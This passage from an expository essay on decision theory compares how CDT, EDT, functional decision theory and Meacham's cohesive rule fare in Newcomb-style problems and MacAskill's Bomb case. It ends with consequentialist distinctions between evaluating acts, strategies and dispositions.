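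The causal version also recommends that she bet on the Yankees, and it removes the instability because her initial credence stays at 90%. FDT recommends the same bet if it compares whole policies.

Meacham concludes from the two cases that the argument from results cannot favour EDT over CDT. One can either ignore the argument or count it against both theories. He thinks cohesive rules have the advantage of avoiding the argument, but only the evidential version avoids it completely, since a causal cohesive agent still takes both boxes if the prediction was made before her birth.

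### Testing a theory as one would test a drug

Greene gives the most developed defence of judging theories by results. He calls a theory "success-first" if it aims to connect rationality more closely with success, rather than to support a particular definition of expected utility. He compares decision theorists to researchers testing a drug. Both vary one thing, hold other causes fixed and measure the effect, although decision theorists do so only in thought experiments.

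The experiment's result depends on whether we vary people's acts or their theories. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more, whether box B is opaque or transparent. If we vary the theory that people use and let the predictor respond, people with a one-boxing theory usually get $1 million. On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether to test acts or theories, though they can agree about what causes what.

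Greene prefers to test theories because he finds it odd to think of rationality as a handicap. If people have the same goals and abilities, equally accurate beliefs and equal luck, he thinks those who tend to do best are the most rational. A causal theorist could reply that someone who finds a full box and someone who finds an empty one have not had equal luck. Greene would presumably answer that the two people's theories explain the difference, but this answer assumes that we should be testing theories.

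He also sets conditions for a fair test. The agents' beliefs must match the objective chances, they must have unlimited capacity to calculate, and their rewards must not depend on which theory they follow as such. The last condition excludes a demon who kills everyone who follows CDT. If someone poisoned all the patients who took a flu drug, their deaths would not show that the drug was ineffective. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because the predictor responds only to which boxes people will take.

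Greene's test treats the smoking lesion differently from a predictor, as FDT does. Giving people a new decision theory wouldn't change who has the lesion, so a theory that rules out smoking would only deprive them of pleasure. But his test doesn't support FDT when the prediction precedes the agent's birth, because an experiment on decision theories can begin only when an agent is able to adopt one. Greene says that including earlier predictions would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality.

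Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes this kind of comparison exact. Imagine a policy-maker who can impose one decision theory on a whole population, and who wants the theory that would produce the highest average utility. Let c be the probability that the predictor would expect two-boxing if people followed CDT, and let e be the same probability if they followed EDT. With the usual prizes, the averages are

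CDT: $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000,000

EDT: (1 − e) × $1,000,000

CDT therefore does better only if c − e is less than 0.001. If the predictor can detect the imposed theory and is right 99% of the time, the difference is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and people get $979,000 more on average under EDT. If the predictor looks only at facts that the new theory wouldn't change, such as age, the difference is zero and people get $1,000 more under CDT.

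Sjölander doesn't assess FDT, but the calculation covers any theory that has everyone take the same number of boxes, as long as theories that give the same advice lead to the same predictions. If the first predictor models people's reasoning, FDT recommends one box in the first example and two in the second, so it does well in both. FDT does $1,000 worse than CDT if the prediction was made before the imposed theory could affect it.

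Sjölander also proves a result that favours CDT in ordinary cases. If people's beliefs are correct and a theory affects their utility only through their acts, CDT does at least as well as any other theory that has everyone perform the same act. A predictor who responds to people's theories violates the second condition.

### Two-boxers who are always richer

Neal describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the argument from results seems to favour two-boxing. The predictor makes the same prediction for everyone in a population, based on a good estimate of what most of them would do. Everyone knows that either 80% or 20% of the population would take one box. If it is 80%, every opaque box contains the million, and if it is 20%, every opaque box is empty.

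Suppose a woman in this population begins by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, the probability that most people would do the same is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, but within any population, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. EDT favors one-boxing only because each person's choice is treated as a sign of what the majority will do.

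But one-boxers come out ahead if we pool the results from different populations. Suppose there are two towns of 100 people each:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Town where most people take one box | 80 people, $1,000,000 each | 20 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Town where most people take both | 20 people, $0 each | 80 people, $1,000 each |
| Average over both towns | $800,000 | $201,000 |

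Two-boxers are richer than one-boxers within each town but poorer overall, because most of them live in the town with empty boxes. Neal recognises a similar pattern in groups of people who play the prisoner's dilemma, and replies that nobody can choose which group she belongs to. That seems right if we want to know what a choice would do for the person making it, but an evidential theorist will still prefer to use the average over both towns.

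The case counts most clearly against evidential rules, including the evidential cohesive rule. Whether it counts against FDT depends on how the woman's reasoning relates to her neighbours'. The predictor has never modelled her, so if her neighbours only share her background, she should take both boxes under FDT too. If she thinks many of them compute the same function as she does, she may take one box under FDT, which will leave her $1,000 poorer than the two-boxers in her town.

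Neal thinks that CDT can also recommend one-boxing when the predictor is almost perfect. Such accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts, and he assumes that the simulation would be conscious. The agent therefore can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose she gives each a probability of one half, and the simulated person wants the real one to be rich. According to CDT, the expected gain from taking one box rather than both is then 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Followers of CDT would get the million too, so FDT would have no advantage in the case where the predictor most clearly runs the agent's decision procedure.

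### Results in the situation one faces or over a lifetime

Schwarz questions whether FDT's followers do better at all. In his Blackmail case, Stormy can ruin Donald by exposing something he has done, and she demands $1 to keep quiet. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and Donald will never be in such a position again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay.

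Once the demand has arrived, someone who follows CDT pays and loses $1, while someone who follows FDT refuses and is ruined. Over a lifetime, the follower of FDT may do better because he is less likely to face the demand. But if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and people who would pay always receive the demand, refusing is better on average only if fewer than one in a million refusers receive it. If the blackmailer is less accurate than that, FDT itself would recommend paying the dollar.

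Schwarz grants that purely selfish people might do better over their lives with FDT in a world like ours. But he points out that changing what people want can bring much the same benefit. Stormy has no reason to threaten a proud follower of CDT who would rather be ruined than pay, and twins who care about each other will cooperate. To design a successful agent, Schwarz would build one that follows CDT and cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems almost never arise.

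In Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Followers of CDT in his position stay childless and have much better lives.

A commenter on Schwarz's essay replies that the story doesn't work if every generation faces the same choice, because the first father would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz's version doesn't require every generation to face the choice, since the man only thinks it likely that his father did. The evidential cohesive rule may give the same advice as FDT, depending on which credences it starts from. If it starts from ur-priors that leave open whether the man exists, a strategy of having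 children makes his existence more likely. If it starts from the first credences he actually had, he already existed when he had them, so he should stay childless.

In a later comment, Schwarz says he would rather compare theories over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better by this test, but admits he can't prove the test is the right one.

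Even if we hold the agent's situation fixed, CDT doesn't always give the better result. Neal discusses a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A predictor that is right 80% of the time puts $100 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and the other box is always empty. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on the prediction. A bet that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. CDT recommends betting that it was right, for an expected gain of 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5. Yet whatever the predictor did, reversing both of her decisions would have left her $50 richer. Neal replies that nobody could set up this case by ordinary means, and that if the predictor worked by simulating her thoughts, CDT would lead to a sensible choice.

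### What Yudkowsky and Soares measure

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares keep changing what they mean by success. He finds at least six measures in their paper:

- how much utility people who follow a theory get out of life
- the average they would get if they faced a problem repeatedly
- the utility they can expect, with no stated time from which to calculate it
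- what theories tend to achieve in practice
- how well theories do in a limited class of "fair" problems
- what the agent would get in possible worlds other than her own

MacAskill thinks they usually mean the first. They argue, for example, that it would be great news that one's daughter followed FDT. He answers that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He would also be glad that she followed none of these theories in daily life, because nobody's brain could do the calculations.

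Yudkowsky and Soares try to answer the first of these objections by comparing the theories only on fair problems. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT on such problems. Schwarz asks what kind of dependence they mean. If they mean evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If they mean causal dependence, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

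Greene's condition is clearer, since it excludes only rewards and punishments for following a particular theory. But it doesn't guarantee that FDT wins, because Procreation still meets the condition if we say that the father reasoned as the son does, without mentioning FDT.

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski proposes a more precise measure, the expected utility of a policy according to the prior for the decision problem. He thinks that anyone who states a problem should have in mind a definite way for agents to get into it. We should then judge a policy by everything that could happen to agents who enter that way. With transparent boxes, this means counting the people who find B empty as well as those who find it full.

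Demski's measure is well defined for a single agent who is uncertain only about ordinary facts, but it is also the quantity that agents should maximise under updateless decision theory. The cohesive rule maximises nearly the same quantity by definition. MacAskill finds the measure unconvincing as a way to choose between theories, and someone who thinks agents should use everything they now know has no reason to accept it.

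### Whether any measure is neutral

Each main measure agrees with one of the competing theories. The table assumes that box B is opaque and that the predictor models the agent's reasoning.

| How to measure success | Newcomb's problem | Prediction before birth | Smoking lesion | Theory with the same verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the act and hold everything it doesn't cause fixed | Both | Both | Smoke | CDT |
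| Compare the average results of people who act differently | B alone | B alone | Refrain | EDT |
| Have the agent adopt a rule as early as she can | B alone | Both | Smoke | Causal cohesive rule with early binding |
| Change the output of the decision function wherever it matters | B alone | B alone | Smoke | FDT |

Measures can also differ in whether they account for what the agent has observed, which separates EDT from the evidential cohesive rule when the boxes are transparent. None of these measures is neutral, because each depends on a view about what to hold fixed. FDT "gets more utility" in all three problems only if we measure utility in FDT's own way.

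The argument from results needs no neutral measure if each theory is held to its own standard. Meacham suggests in a footnote that the argument's force comes from cases where an ideally rational follower of a theory can foresee that one act would generally leave her richer, and then chooses another. An evidential agent is in this position before she looks into the transparent boxes and before she hears the first baseball prediction. A causal agent is in a similar position if she can still influence the prediction. But if the predictor acted before she was born, she never thinks that one-boxing would make her richer, only that one-boxers tend to find more money. In this form, the argument gives evidential and causal agents a reason to rank strategies from an earlier starting point, but it gives a causal agent no reason to adopt FDT's way of supposing.

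## The Bomb case: choosing to burn to death

The best-known objection to judging choices from an earlier starting point is a case called Bomb, which MacAskill sets out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A woman faces two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict which box she would take. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right, and put nothing there if it predicted Left. It makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, the predictor told her that it had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left.

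MacAskill also rules out any later advantage from taking Left. The woman is the last person in the universe and has a happy life. She will never meet another agent, and nobody has predicted any of her future choices, so she has no reputation to protect.

Under EDT and CDT, she pays the $100 and lives. FDT recommends taking Left, because if her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, so the box would be empty and she would save $100. MacAskill finds this recommendation much less plausible than even the worst ones from EDT or CDT.

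### Guaranteed Payoffs

Taking Left violates a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility, because each act has only one possible outcome. The woman can see the bomb and knows what Right costs, so she should take Right.

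One might object that nobody should be certain of what she sees. MacAskill replies that, on some views, people are certain of whatever their evidence includes, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would be enough. The case works even without near-certainty. Suppose burning is as bad for her as losing $1 billion, and she is only 50% sure that the bomb is real. Given her current credences, Left has an expected cost of $500 million and Right costs $100.

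Guaranteed Payoffs also requires people to take both transparent boxes when both are full, and not to pay the driver once they are safely in the city. Vaniver, a commenter who edited Soares and Levinstein's paper, adds a bet on a fair coin. A bettor wins $200 if she calls the toss correctly and owes $100 if she doesn't. She can back out after losing, but the other party pays her winnings only if it predicts that she would have paid her losses. Someone who would pay expects to gain 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50, while someone who would back out gains nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should back out once she has lost.

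People who accept one-boxing with transparent boxes have therefore already rejected the principle, so citing it won't change their minds. They still have to decide whether they can accept the verdict in Bomb.

### What the simulated woman sees

MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated woman also sees a bomb, and as Wei Dai points out in a comment on the essay, the answer changes what updateless theories recommend. Suppose the simulation sees that Left is empty. It will take Left, which is free and safe, so the predictor will leave Left empty. If the real woman sees a bomb, the predictor must have made a mistake, and her reaction to the bomb had no influence on the prediction. Her best strategy is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if it contains a bomb, at an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × $100. In this version, updateless theories recommend Right when she sees a bomb, as everyone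 else does, so the case is no objection to them.

The recommendation to take Left arises only if the simulated agent sees a bomb. Another commenter worries that this makes the story circular. The note reports the prediction, but the predictor can't simulate the agent reading the note until it knows what the note will say. The predictor could avoid this problem by working out what the agent would do if she saw a bomb and a note saying it had predicted Right.

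Schmied rewrites the case this way and calls the result Bomb*. Both boxes are transparent. Omega predicted which box the agent would take on seeing a bomb in Left. It put a bomb there if it predicted Right and kept the box empty if it predicted Left. Schmied drops the simulation, which he considers unnecessary, so Omega may have used any method to predict the choice. He also replaces the $100 charge with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. The calculations below use his rules but keep MacAskill's $100.

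### The evidential cohesive verdict

Neither Meacham, whose paper is nine years older than Bomb, nor MacAskill applies the cohesive rule to the case, so the following calculation is not theirs. Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for the woman as burning to death. On the evidential version, her strategies have these expected costs:

| Strategy | Chance of a bomb in Left | Expected cost |
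|---|---|---|
| Take Left whatever she sees | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ × D |
| Take Right if she sees a bomb, Left if she doesn't | almost 1 | almost $100 |
| Take Right whatever she sees | almost 1 | $100 |
| Take Left if she sees a bomb, Right if she doesn't | 10⁻²⁴ | almost $100, plus 10⁻²⁴ × D |

Someone who follows the tempting strategy of taking Left unless it contains a bomb will almost always find one and pay to take Right, because Omega bases its prediction on what she would do if she saw a bomb.

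Always taking Left is the best strategy if 10⁻²⁴ × D is less than $100, that is, if D is less than $10²⁶. The cohesive rule then requires her to take Left even though she can see the bomb. The probability that she would face the boxes at all doesn't matter, because it multiplies every cost equally.

If burning is worse for her than losing $10²⁶, she should take Right, so the rule does not require her to die. But few people could consistently claim to have such values, because they would also have to think it worth paying $10²⁰ to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of burning. Someone who refuses to put any finite value on burning would take Right too, but for her the slightest change in the risk of burning would outweigh everything else in life.

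A high value of D also does little to help the theory, because for any finite D a critic can choose an error rate low enough to make Left the better strategy. Schmied suggests imagining a less terrible outcome instead. A commenter on MacAskill's essay proposes replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, always taking Left costs $10 on average, and taking Right on seeing the fine costs about $99. Under the rule, she then accepts a $1,000 fine that she could avoid for $100.

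The commenter proposed this change because people reason badly about tiny probabilities of terrible outcomes. Most people would refuse to press a button for $100 if it had a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning them to death. This bias may explain some of the horror of Bomb, and the fine is certainly easier to accept. But someone deciding whether to press the button doesn't know whether it will kill her, while the woman in Bomb knows what Left will do, so the bias can't be the whole explanation.

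The figure of $10²⁶ also assumes that she trusted the predictor from the start. The cohesive rule uses her initial credences, so trusting the predictor now isn't enough. Suppose she initially thought she was a billion times more likely to meet a genuine predictor than an equally convincing impostor who puts a bomb in Left whatever she would do. The expected loss from always taking Left is then about 10⁻⁹ × D, almost all of it due to the risk of meeting an impostor rather than the predictor's tiny error rate. She should therefore take Right if burning is worse than losing about $100 billion.

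### The causal cohesive verdict

Schmied writes that Meacham's theory has the same drawback as FDT, because it also implies that burning to death in Bomb* is rational. The evidential version does imply this for most values of D, but not every causal version does. Meacham's paper does not include the calculation.

Suppose Omega made its prediction before the woman had any credences. Imaging on a strategy then leaves her initial credence in a bomb, b, unchanged.

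| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Take Left whatever she sees | b × D |
| Take Right if she sees a bomb, Left if she doesn't | b × $100 |
| Take Right whatever she sees | $100 |
| Take Left if she sees a bomb, Right if she doesn't | b × D + (1 − b) × $100 |

If b is between 0 and 1 and burning is worse than losing $100, the best strategy is to take Right on seeing a bomb and Left otherwise. She pays and lives, however accurate Omega is. (If b were exactly zero, the rule would permit either box after she saw a bomb, because her choice there would add nothing to any score.)

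The predictor is "long-dead", but it may still have acted after the woman was born. If it did, the verdict depends on which of the two readings of the causal version we use. The table below shows what she should do on seeing the bomb in Bomb*, assuming that she trusted the predictor from the start and that burning is worse than losing $100 but not as bad as losing $10²⁶.

| Theory | Prediction during her life | Prediction before her birth |
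|---|---|---|
| EDT and CDT | Right | Right |
| Cohesive, evidential | Left | Left |
| Cohesive, causal (conduct) | Right | Right |
| Cohesive, causal (early binding) | Left | Right |
| FDT | Left | Left |

The causal versions avoid the objection only when they treat the prediction as fixed. Treating it as fixed also leads them to recommend taking both boxes in the corresponding versions of Newcomb's problem, so someone who adopted the cohesive rule in order to take only one box there can't avoid the objection this way.

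### How she came to face the boxes

Demski replies to MacAskill that we should judge the agent's policy, as before, by everything that could happen to agents who enter the problem. He calls the way they enter it the problem's construction, which in Bomb includes all the cases in which the predictor was right. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left on seeing a bomb will do better than someone who would take Right.

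Demski adds that this verdict needs no unusual theory of counterfactuals. We can describe the case as a one-player game in which always taking Left is the best strategy for the whole game, while taking Right is the best move once she sees the bomb. This supports the evidential cohesive calculation, which also uses only ordinary conditional probabilities.

Asking for a construction is reasonable and exposes the gap in MacAskill's original story, but Bomb* has a clear construction, and the woman in it still burns. Demski grants that his approach in a sense "changes the problem", because MacAskill describes it from the point of view of someone who already knows that the bomb is there. If the woman faced the same two boxes and no one had predicted her choice, she should pay the $100 under Demski's theory. So on his theory, whether she should save her life depends on what a dead predictor would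 have done in other circumstances.

Demski compares her to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then complains that the bet was irrational. Vaniver similarly compares criticizing her choice to mocking people for boarding a plane that later crashed. The gambler and the passengers made sensible choices under uncertainty and had bad luck, but they can no longer change their minds, whereas the woman can still take Right. She is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that her plane will crash and boards anyway.

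A defender can answer that if she were the kind of person who turns back at the gate, she would almost certainly have had to pay the $100. That is correct, but the analogies don't support it. They show that a good choice can turn out badly, which MacAskill doesn't deny.

### Whether she might be the simulation

In another comment, Stuart Armstrong argues that if the predictor simulated the woman seeing a bomb, she should take Left because she is almost certainly the simulation. Her choice would then keep the bomb out of the real woman's box.

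This depends on what she already expects to do. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation. If she would take Left, the simulated woman sees a bomb every time, while the real woman sees one only when the predictor makes a mistake. Her credence that she is real should therefore be about 10⁻²⁴, and taking Left seems safe. If she would take Right, both women almost always see a bomb, so her credence that she is real should be about one half. Taking Left would then give her an even chance of burning and an even chance of saving the real woman $100. The argument thus tends to support whichever choice she already expects to make.

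Bentham's Bulldog offers two other replies in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows she is real. Second, decision theorists usually assume self-interest, and a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care about the real woman's money or safety.

The stipulation is harder to make than it looks, because an accurate simulation would have to reproduce the woman's reasoning, including any step that starts from "I am conscious". Still, if the simulation really is not conscious, there is no one in it to mislead, and the woman who reasons this way reaches a true conclusion. The point about self-interest applies only to people with the indexical values that Dai describes.

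The defence depends on a simulation, and Bomb* doesn't include one. A commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious. If so, an error rate of 10⁻²⁴ might guarantee that someone else has faced the same choice. But that claim is disputed, and a defence of taking Left shouldn't have to rely on it. Armstrong himself says that she should take Right if the predictor didn't simulate her and she knows that it predicted Right. FDT still recommends Left in that case, as long as the prediction depends on her decision function. Schmied, who is sympathetic to FDT, thinks the simulation argument helps build intuition but doesn't explain what to do if one really is in the situation.

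### A branch of almost no weight

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) answers MacAskill by pointing out that people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. Some defenders go further and deny that we should take the situation for granted. One commenter on that essay argues that such a thought experiment describes an observation and tests how the agent would respond to it, and that whether the observation ever occurs depends partly on her response. If she would take Left, the commenter says, the scene with the bomb is "almost completely not real". Another commenter objects that whatever is happening to her is real by definition.

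The disagreement is partly about how to read the problem. If MacAskill is asking only how a good strategy would respond to a bomb, the defenders' answer is reasonable. But he stipulates that the bomb is there, and because the predictor can err, a woman who would take Left can find herself facing a bomb, however rarely.

A low prior probability is not in itself a reason to neglect something that has happened. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of a hundred million to one should still collect the prize. The cohesive rule also implies this, because a strategy of collecting prizes has no downside when the ticket loses. In Bomb*, the prior probability matters only because the agent's response to the bomb also affects whether she has to pay in all the other cases. As in counterfactual mugging, a defender of the rule has to give some reason why those cases still count, other than the improbability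 of her own.

According to Schmied, proponents sometimes say that by taking Left the woman spares 999,999,999,999,999,999,999,999 other versions of herself from paying. If those versions existed and she cared about them all equally, burning to death might be a worthwhile sacrifice. But Schmied points out that we have no reason to think they exist, and MacAskill describes her as the only person left in the universe.

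### Bentham's Bulldog's restatement

Bentham's Bulldog revived the objection in June 2026. He argues that it doesn't matter how rare the case is, because the woman knows what is in the box and would be setting herself on fire for no benefit. Some defenders told him that "for no benefit" is unfair, because she benefits from being disposed to take Left. He replies that when she chooses, she knows that taking Left will bring her nothing.

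Bentham's Bulldog also describes a case in which the terrible choice is common. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor that is 99.9% accurate then predicts whether you would painfully cut off your own leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. It wakes you only if it predicts that you would. Suppose being awake is worth 100 units of utility and losing the leg costs 20. People who would cut off the leg can expect 0.999 × (100 − 20) = 79.92, and people who wouldn't can expect 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. FDT and the evidential cohesive rule therefore both recommend cutting it off. He thinks this is crazy, since by then you are already awake.

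Almost everyone who follows FDT in this case will wake up and lose a leg, so a defender can't dismiss it as improbable. But the defender has a better reply to the charge that they lose the leg for no benefit. They have had thirty years of waking life that they would almost certainly have missed if they had been unwilling to lose it. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000 and no rescuer to thank. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay even without owing anyone gratitude has a reason to accept this verdict too.

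That answer isn't available in Bomb. The woman there is about to die for the sake of a $100 saving that she never received.

Another response compares Bomb to extortion. In Schwarz's Blackmail case, for example, people who would refuse to pay are seldom threatened. Many people would think a firm was right to refuse a ransom even if the criminal had wrongly expected it to pay and the firm lost its data. However, a real firm that refuses may also discourage the next attack, and MacAskill excludes any such advantage from Bomb. The comparison therefore gives the woman no new reason to take Left.

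In a reply on Bentham's Bulldog's site, a reader who accepts this family of theories concedes that Bomb is a tough example and that saying the agent changes the past is a bad defence. But the reader objects that critics dismiss the theories altogether because of the verdict, when they could reject the verdict and still find important ideas in the theories.

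## What should be called rational: acts, strategies or agents

In Bomb, the woman's good strategy leads her to a terrible act. Several philosophers think we can accept both judgements, as long as we don't assume that whatever makes a strategy rational also makes each of its acts rational. Ethicists worked out most of the distinctions we need while arguing about consequentialism, the view that we should judge things morally by their consequences.

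### Direct and indirect evaluation

An evaluative focal point is a kind of thing that a theory evaluates, such as acts, rules, motives or whole people. Shelly Kagan discusses the idea in *Evaluative Focal Points* (2000). The two best-known forms of consequentialism start from different focal points, as the definitions given by Ord (2008), in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, make clear:

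- **Act consequentialism:** an act is right if and only if it would lead to a better outcome than any available alternative.
- **Rule consequentialism:** the best set of rules is the one whose widespread adoption would lead to a better outcome than that of any alternative set. An act is right if and only if it complies with the best set of rules.

Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house, but a stranger would benefit slightly more from your afternoon. An act consequentialist evaluates your act directly, by its own consequences, and concludes that you should help the stranger. A rule consequentialist evaluates it indirectly, by whether it fits rules that have good consequences. The best such rules probably require you to keep promises in cases like this.

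In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill also distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. He refers readers to Toby Ord's thesis, *Beyond action*, on this distinction. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early.

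Consequentialists use this distinction to answer the charge that their theory defeats itself because people who try to apply it do more harm than people who don't. Ord (2005) explains their reply in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*: consequentialism requires people to make decisions in whatever way leads to the best outcome, not to calculate all the time. Causal theorists can say something similar about Newcomb's problem. According to *Why one-box?*, a post on LessWrong, a two-boxer can agree that the best type of agent to be is a one-boxer, and that the best theory to follow in future Newcomb problems is one that recommends one-boxing. She can still hold that taking both boxes is the rational decision.

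We can now classify the main theories:

| Theory | What it evaluates directly | What makes an act right or rational |
|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism | Acts | Its consequences |
| Rule consequentialism | Sets of rules | Compliance with the best set |
| CDT and EDT | Acts | Its expected utility |
| Cohesive decision theory | Comprehensive strategies | Fit with a best strategy |
| FDT | Outputs of the decision function | Being the best output |

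MacAskill finds it unclear whether Yudkowsky and Soares mean to assess acts, agents, decision procedures or outputs. The last row is based on the later paper by Levinstein and Soares.

### Schmied's objection to the cohesive rule

Schmied objects in a footnote that Meacham's theory takes acts as its focal point, and so has to call it rational to burn to death in Bomb*. He gives the objection in a single sentence, but it seems to need four premises:

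1. Cohesive decision theory has acts as its evaluative focal point.
2. In Bomb*, it prescribes taking the box with the bomb.
3. If a theory has acts as its focal point and prescribes an act, it implies that the act is rational.
4. It is implausible that this act is rational.

We can grant the second premise for the evidential version, provided burning is not astronomically bad for the woman. The first premise is ambiguous. Cohesive theory judges strategies, and only strategies, by their consequences, and it judges acts by how well they fit a best strategy. If a theory's focal point is whatever it evaluates directly, the premise is false, and cohesive theory has the same structure as rule consequentialism.

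But cohesive decision theory still evaluates acts. Meacham says that an agent "should perform the act picked out" by a best strategy, and he presents decision theory as an account of prudential rationality. On MacAskill's definition, a theory can evaluate a focal point indirectly, so acts are a focal point of cohesive decision theory even though it evaluates them through strategies. The objection requires only that acts be a focal point.

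A defender also cannot say that taking Left is merely the unfortunate result of a useful way of thinking, because Meacham's rule is a criterion for acts and applies to the woman however she reasons.

Once we correct the first premise, the complaint becomes that Meacham lets the value of a strategy determine what someone should do even when she can see that following it will be a disaster, rather than that he evaluates the wrong kind of thing.

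### Is this rule-worship?

Act consequentialists make the same complaint about rule consequentialism. If we care about rules only because they lead to good outcomes, it seems perverse to follow one when breaking it would clearly have a better outcome. J. J. C. Smart called this "rule-worship". He also argued that adding an exception for every such case turns rule consequentialism back into act consequentialism.

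The cohesive rule is easier to defend against this objection than most moral rules are. "Keep your promises" is a blunt rule, and people notice when it doesn't fit a case, but comprehensive strategies already allow for every exception. The strategy "Take Left unless there is a bomb in it" does worse than always taking Left because Omega responds to the exception. Smart's remedy is therefore already part of the rule. It makes the rule collapse into standard theory in ordinary cases, where nobody responds to exceptions, but not in Bomb*.

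The cohesive rule is harder to defend in another respect. Helping your friend instead of the stranger supports a practice that benefits real people, even if that afternoon would have been better spent elsewhere. But nobody benefits when the woman takes Left, because the savings that make her strategy a good one would have come only in outcomes that didn't happen.

Rule consequentialists also face the "ideal world" objection that rules that would be best if everyone adopted them can be harmful when most people don't. A country that disarms because universal disarmament would be best may be invaded. The cohesive rule has a similar problem within one person's life, as the alcoholic's trip to the bar showed.

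### Global CDT: judging acts and agents separately

The most direct way to avoid calling the woman's act rational is to evaluate acts and dispositions separately. MacAskill proposes to do this with Global CDT. Under this theory, for every kind of thing we might evaluate, the right one is whichever maximises causal expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person you are. He thinks this captures what is attractive about FDT without its problems.

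The approach comes from ethics. In *Global Consequentialism*, Pettit and Smith (2000) say that the right act is the best one available, the right motives are the best ones available, and so on for everything else. Kagan applies this to the weather and sewer systems too. Thornley reports that one reason to want such a theory is that it can express more than a theory of acts alone. For example, it lets us praise someone's character while criticising what she did.

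Some of this vocabulary is awkward. Ord notes that Pettit and Smith call motives "right", whereas Parfit calls them only "best" and reserves "ought" for acts. McElwee, in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, questions whether consequentialism is as plausible for motives, character traits and eye colours as it is for acts. But Global CDT doesn't depend on calling a disposition right. Its defenders can escape Schmied's objection by saying only that taking Left is irrational and that the disposition to take it was the best one to have.

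Evaluating dispositions separately matters because they can have effects that don't come from the acts they lead to. *When a Free Act Costs a Motive* (McDougal 2022) discusses Robert Adams's example of Jack, who visits Chartres cathedral wanting only to see as much of it as he can. This desire makes the visit more enjoyable than it would be if he kept asking himself how best to spend his time. Such effects matter much more when there are predictors, since someone disposed to leave the $1,000 behind gets her million because of that disposition, before she acts.

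Ord points out that we also have to specify the role in which we are evaluating something. He develops Kagan's remark that rules have no results by themselves, only when people accept, teach, mock or break them. The same is true of strategies. Taking Left despite the bomb is an excellent strategy for the woman to have had when Omega examined her, but a disastrous one for her to adopt now, so calling it the best strategy is incomplete unless we specify the role. Meacham's formula evaluates strategies in the role of being followed from the start, and a critic can ask why that role should determine what she does today.

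For this reason, global CDT gives different answers at different times. Before Omega makes its prediction, being disposed to take Left has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × D, where D is the financial loss that would be as bad as burning, and being disposed to take Right costs about $100. Once the bomb is in the box, the first disposition costs D and the second still costs $100. So it was best for her to be disposed to take Left before the prediction, but it is best for her to be disposed to take Right now.

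### Whether the two judgements conflict

Adams used the example of Jack to argue against evaluating acts and motives separately. Jack has the best motive, wanting to see everything, but it leads him to do the wrong thing. He stays too late, looking at forgettable corners of the building when he should be finding a good hotel. McDougal explains how two further assumptions turn this into a charge of inconsistency. The first is that if Jack ought to have the motive and ought to leave early, then he ought to do both. The second is that if he ought to do both, then he can. But the motive seems to prevent him from leaving early.

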